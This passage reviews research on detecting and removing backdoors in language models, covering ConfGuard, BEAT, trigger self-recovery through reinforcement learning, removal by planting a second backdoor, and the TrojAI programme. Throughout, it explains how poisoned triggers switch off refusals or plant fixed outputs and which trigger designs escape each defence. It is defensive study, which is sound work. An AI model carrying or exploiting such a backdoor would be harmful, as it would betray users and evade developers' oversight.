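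| Defence | Fixed strings | Syntax | Style | What the defender must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the model's confidence | Tested | Tested | Tested | The backdoor produces a fixed output |
| Probing with a harmful request | Tested | One pattern tested | Not tested | The backdoor switches off refusals |
| Training the model to name its trigger | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | The backdoor's effect |
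| Planting and removing a second backdoor | Tested | Tested | Tested | The backdoor's effect |

None of the four papers tests a common word that users would type without knowing it was a trigger. Wang and colleagues describe that threat, but their word triggers are rare strings.

### Watching the model's confidence

As a language model writes, the probability of its most likely next token normally rises and falls. Many words could follow "The film is", for example, so the model gives none of them a very high probability. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoored model writes its planted output with almost no such variation, an effect they call "sequence lock".

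Wang and colleagues attribute this effect to repetition. If an attacker plants the same output in 10% of 10,000 training examples and the developer trains for three rounds, the model sees that output 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. They cite earlier research in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

ConfGuard, their defence, works while the model is writing.

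1. It records the probability of the most likely token at each step.
2. If that probability is above 0.99, it adds one to a counter. Otherwise it resets the counter to zero.
3. When the counter passes 10, it stops the model and flags the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used two datasets of multiple-choice questions and one of conversations, and poisoned 10% of the training data. The planted output was a computer command. The table gives averages over the three models and three datasets, calculated from the individual results.

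| Trigger | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97.8% | 11.7% |
| Syntax | 98.6% | 4.5% |
| Style (Bible, Shakespeare and poetry) | 98.5% | 6.2% |

Triggers based on syntax or style were no harder to detect than rare words, because ConfGuard examines only the output, and the planted answer looks the same however well the trigger is hidden in the question. The check increased the average answer time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

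The false alarm rate varied far more than the detection rate. With a different planted output, ConfGuard flagged 60% of clean answers from one Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had learned these or similar questions before the experiment, which would make its ordinary answers unusually confident. On the conversations, the false alarm rate stayed between 3% and 7%.

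Even that range may understate the false alarm rate in real use, because the tests stopped every answer after 50 tokens. If each 50-token stretch had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ConfGuard would flag about 40% of clean 500-token answers. Real stretches are not independent, but longer answers give the counter more chances to reach its limit.

The method also depends on a fixed output that the model has seen often. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the model in the earlier example would see the planted output only 300 times. Wang and colleagues found lower detection on CommonsenseQA at low poisoning rates. A backdoor that switches off refusals would probably also escape detection, since its answers differ from request to request. Praise for a film studio would probably escape too if the attacker had varied the wording.

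### Probing with a request the model should refuse

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a defence against backdoors that switch off refusals. To use BEAT, the defender only needs to send text to the model and read its answers. ConfGuard also needs the token probabilities, which some providers do not supply.

BEAT relies on a side effect of the trigger. Joining a triggered text to a different harmful request often makes the model stop refusing that request too. The defender can keep a harmful request as a probe, join each incoming text to it, and see how the model's response changes.

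1. From ten harmful requests, the defender picks the one that the model refuses most consistently.
2. The model answers this probe ten times, and the defender stores the first ten words of each answer.
3. When a user's text arrives, the defender adds it to the probe and collects another ten openings.
4. A program measures the distance between the two sets and flags the text if the distance exceeds a threshold.

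The distance is the smallest total change that would turn one set into the other. With **u**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ as the embeddings of the openings before and after the user's text joins the probe, and *K* openings in each set,

$$D=\min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_{ij}\,\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)\bigr)$$

Here *f*ᵢⱼ is the share of opening *i* that the program matches with opening *j*, and each opening has a total weight of 1/*K*. Suppose the model refuses the probe ten times out of ten. If it still refuses every time when a member's film question is added to the probe, the distance is close to 0. If it instead complies eight times out of ten, and a refusal differs from a compliant opening by 0.7, the distance is about 0.56.

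Yi and colleagues tested triggers made of inserted words, phrases or longer strings in Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 models. They also tested five ready-made Llama models whose backdoors came from poisoned human-preference data, which developers use to teach models what people consider a good answer. BEAT detected every triggered request in every test, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

Syntax triggers were harder for BEAT to detect, and joining two texts may weaken them by changing the sentence structure. On the ranking scale that Liu and Zou also used, where 1 is perfect, BEAT scored 0.937 for one sentence pattern and at least 0.98 for every fixed string. Using three probes raised the sentence-pattern score to 0.965. Yi and colleagues do not report a detection rate at 5% false alarms for this trigger.

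Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with BEAT on other backdoors. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, they tested it on five backdoors with fixed strings as triggers. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 100% of triggered inputs for a backdoor that switches off refusals and 90% for one that makes the model write gibberish. For the other three, it detected between 0.5% and 1.5%, less than flagging 5% of texts at random would catch.

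Two of those failures fit BEAT's narrow purpose, which is to catch backdoors that switch off refusals. One backdoor made a chatbot answer questions outside the subject its operator had set, and the other made a model write insecure code. But the third did switch off refusals. The attacker had planted it through a clean-label attack, using harmless questions and unusually cooperative answers. It is unclear why BEAT failed there, so its perfect results may not extend to every backdoor that switches off refusals.

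### Training a model to name its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues defend against backdoors by training a backdoored model to write out its trigger. They call this ability "backdoor self-awareness", though the term means only that the model can produce the trigger when asked. The developer needs the suspect training data and must know what the backdoor does, but doesn't need to know which examples contain the trigger.

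Asking the model for its trigger does not work. The model has learned that the trigger leads to a certain answer, but language models often cannot work backwards from the answer to the trigger. The defence therefore has several stages.

1. The developer adds a reversed copy of each training example, in which the model sees the answer and has to produce the question.
2. The model receives a harmful request without the trigger and proposes a string that might make it comply.
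3. A program adds the string to ten harmful requests and checks how often the model complies.
4. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high reward, makes the model more likely to propose strings that work.

The reward also favours short strings. If *A* is the share of requests on which the string works and *L* is a score for its length, the reward is

$$R=\frac{A+A\,L}{2}$$

*L* is 1 for a single token and 0.525 for 20 tokens. A string that works on 90% of requests therefore scores 0.90 with one token and about 0.69 with 20, while a string that never works scores 0 even if it is short.

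At first, almost every guess fails and the model gets no useful feedback. Shen, Cheng and colleagues therefore store promising guesses and reuse them in later rounds. In a run without stored guesses, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it.

The tests covered five backdoors in Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Success was measured by the overlap between the proposed and real triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. The score of 0.54 was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, because the model found that five were enough.

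The recovered strings can then be used for filtering or repair. To filter inputs, a separate language model checks whether incoming text contains one of these strings or something similar. It classified between 89% and 100% of test inputs correctly. For the clean-label attack, it detected 99.25% of triggered inputs, but its overall accuracy was 91.63%. If both figures come from the same setting, with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, the filter also flagged about 16% of the clean ones.

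To repair the model, the developer adds the strings to harmful requests, pairs these requests with safe answers and retrains the model on them. This lowered ASR from 54–100% to 0–5.1%. But the clean-label model's score on a test of unnecessary refusals fell from 86.8 to 70.4, so it may have become too cautious with harmless requests.

All five triggers were fixed strings, and the method seems poorly suited to other kinds. The program tests each guess by adding it to a request. Adding the words "biblical style" does not put a request into biblical style, so even a correct description of the trigger would earn no reward. To find triggers that work by rewriting the request, the method would need another model to apply the proposed style or sentence pattern.

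### Removing one backdoor by planting another

Iwahana and colleagues remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. They reason that different triggers with the same effect must eventually change the same processes inside the model. For example, a nonsense word and a Shakespearean sentence used as triggers both have to turn a refusal into compliance.

They tested this by measuring how a trigger changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If *h*_ℓ(*x*) is the activation at layer ℓ for request *x*, and *g*(*x*, *t*) is the same request with trigger *t*, the average change over a set of requests *D* is

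$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\bigr]$$

In the middle and later layers, the trigger-activated changes (TAC) from two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1. For triggers of different kinds, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

To weaken an unknown backdoor, the defender first plants a second one with a known trigger and the same effect the unknown one is suspected of having, using 200 examples. The defender then uses another 200 examples to train the model to give safe answers when the known trigger appears. If both backdoors rely on the same internal processes, this training weakens the unknown one too.

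The table shows ASR before and after this treatment in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The defender's own trigger was a made-up word.

| Unknown trigger | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespeare style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Syntax | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Ordinary safety training was much less effective. When Iwahana and colleagues trained the Llama model to refuse harmful requests without planting a second backdoor, the style trigger's attack success rate fell only to 88%. Their method with the second backdoor also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

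Because the defence flags nothing, it has no false alarm rate, but it could make the model give poorer answers or refuse requests unnecessarily. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, rose slightly for Llama and fell by about half a point for Mistral. The study did not test for unnecessary refusals.

That omission matters most for style. Iwahana and colleagues also measured how often models not trained on Bible style complied with harmful requests written in it. Models whose only backdoor was a random string or a sentence pattern complied with 72% to 86% of these requests, but with only 3% to 23% in ordinary wording. Bible style therefore got past the refusals even though it wasn't the trigger. Perhaps the rewriting made many requests harmless, or the models' safety training is less effective on odd wording.

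No comparable figure exists for Shakespeare style in an untampered model, so it is unclear how much of the 87% to 93% came from the backdoor. The control experiment revealed the same problem in classifiers. It also affects the removal rates, because the table counts each refusal as a success even if the rewritten request was no longer harmful and the repaired model was wrong to refuse it.

The defender must also guess the backdoor's effect correctly. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that inserts an insult into answers, removing it barely affected an unknown backdoor that switches off refusals. They suggest planting several backdoors with different effects, which would take more resources and might harm the model. They did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to change the model's activations in an unusual way.

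### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. The programme covered images, text and other kinds of data, and its evaluators tested the research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Work on large language models began after Meta released its first Llama models in 2023. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results.

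The teams mainly used two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model on any text. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, as BadLLM-TG does for classifiers. It takes far more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as the models grew.

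Shen and Cheng, of Purdue University, took part in TrojAI. Their later training method is a form of trigger inversion in which the model proposes the candidate triggers. This approach suits short fixed strings because a program can test each guess, but the number of candidates grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible triggers of one token and 10²⁵ of five. If the trigger is an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, there may be no single string to recover. Reese and colleagues conclude that the range of possible inputs and these subtler triggers make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

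TrojAI also found that models often learn exploitable features that nobody planted, like the tennis balls in Khaddaj and colleagues' image experiment. Shen, Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with their code-writing model, which produced many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code but were not the planted trigger.

Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. A low ASR on one known trigger, as in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, does not rule out a second backdoor with a different effect. The programme recommends combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters while it runs and continued monitoring of its behaviour.
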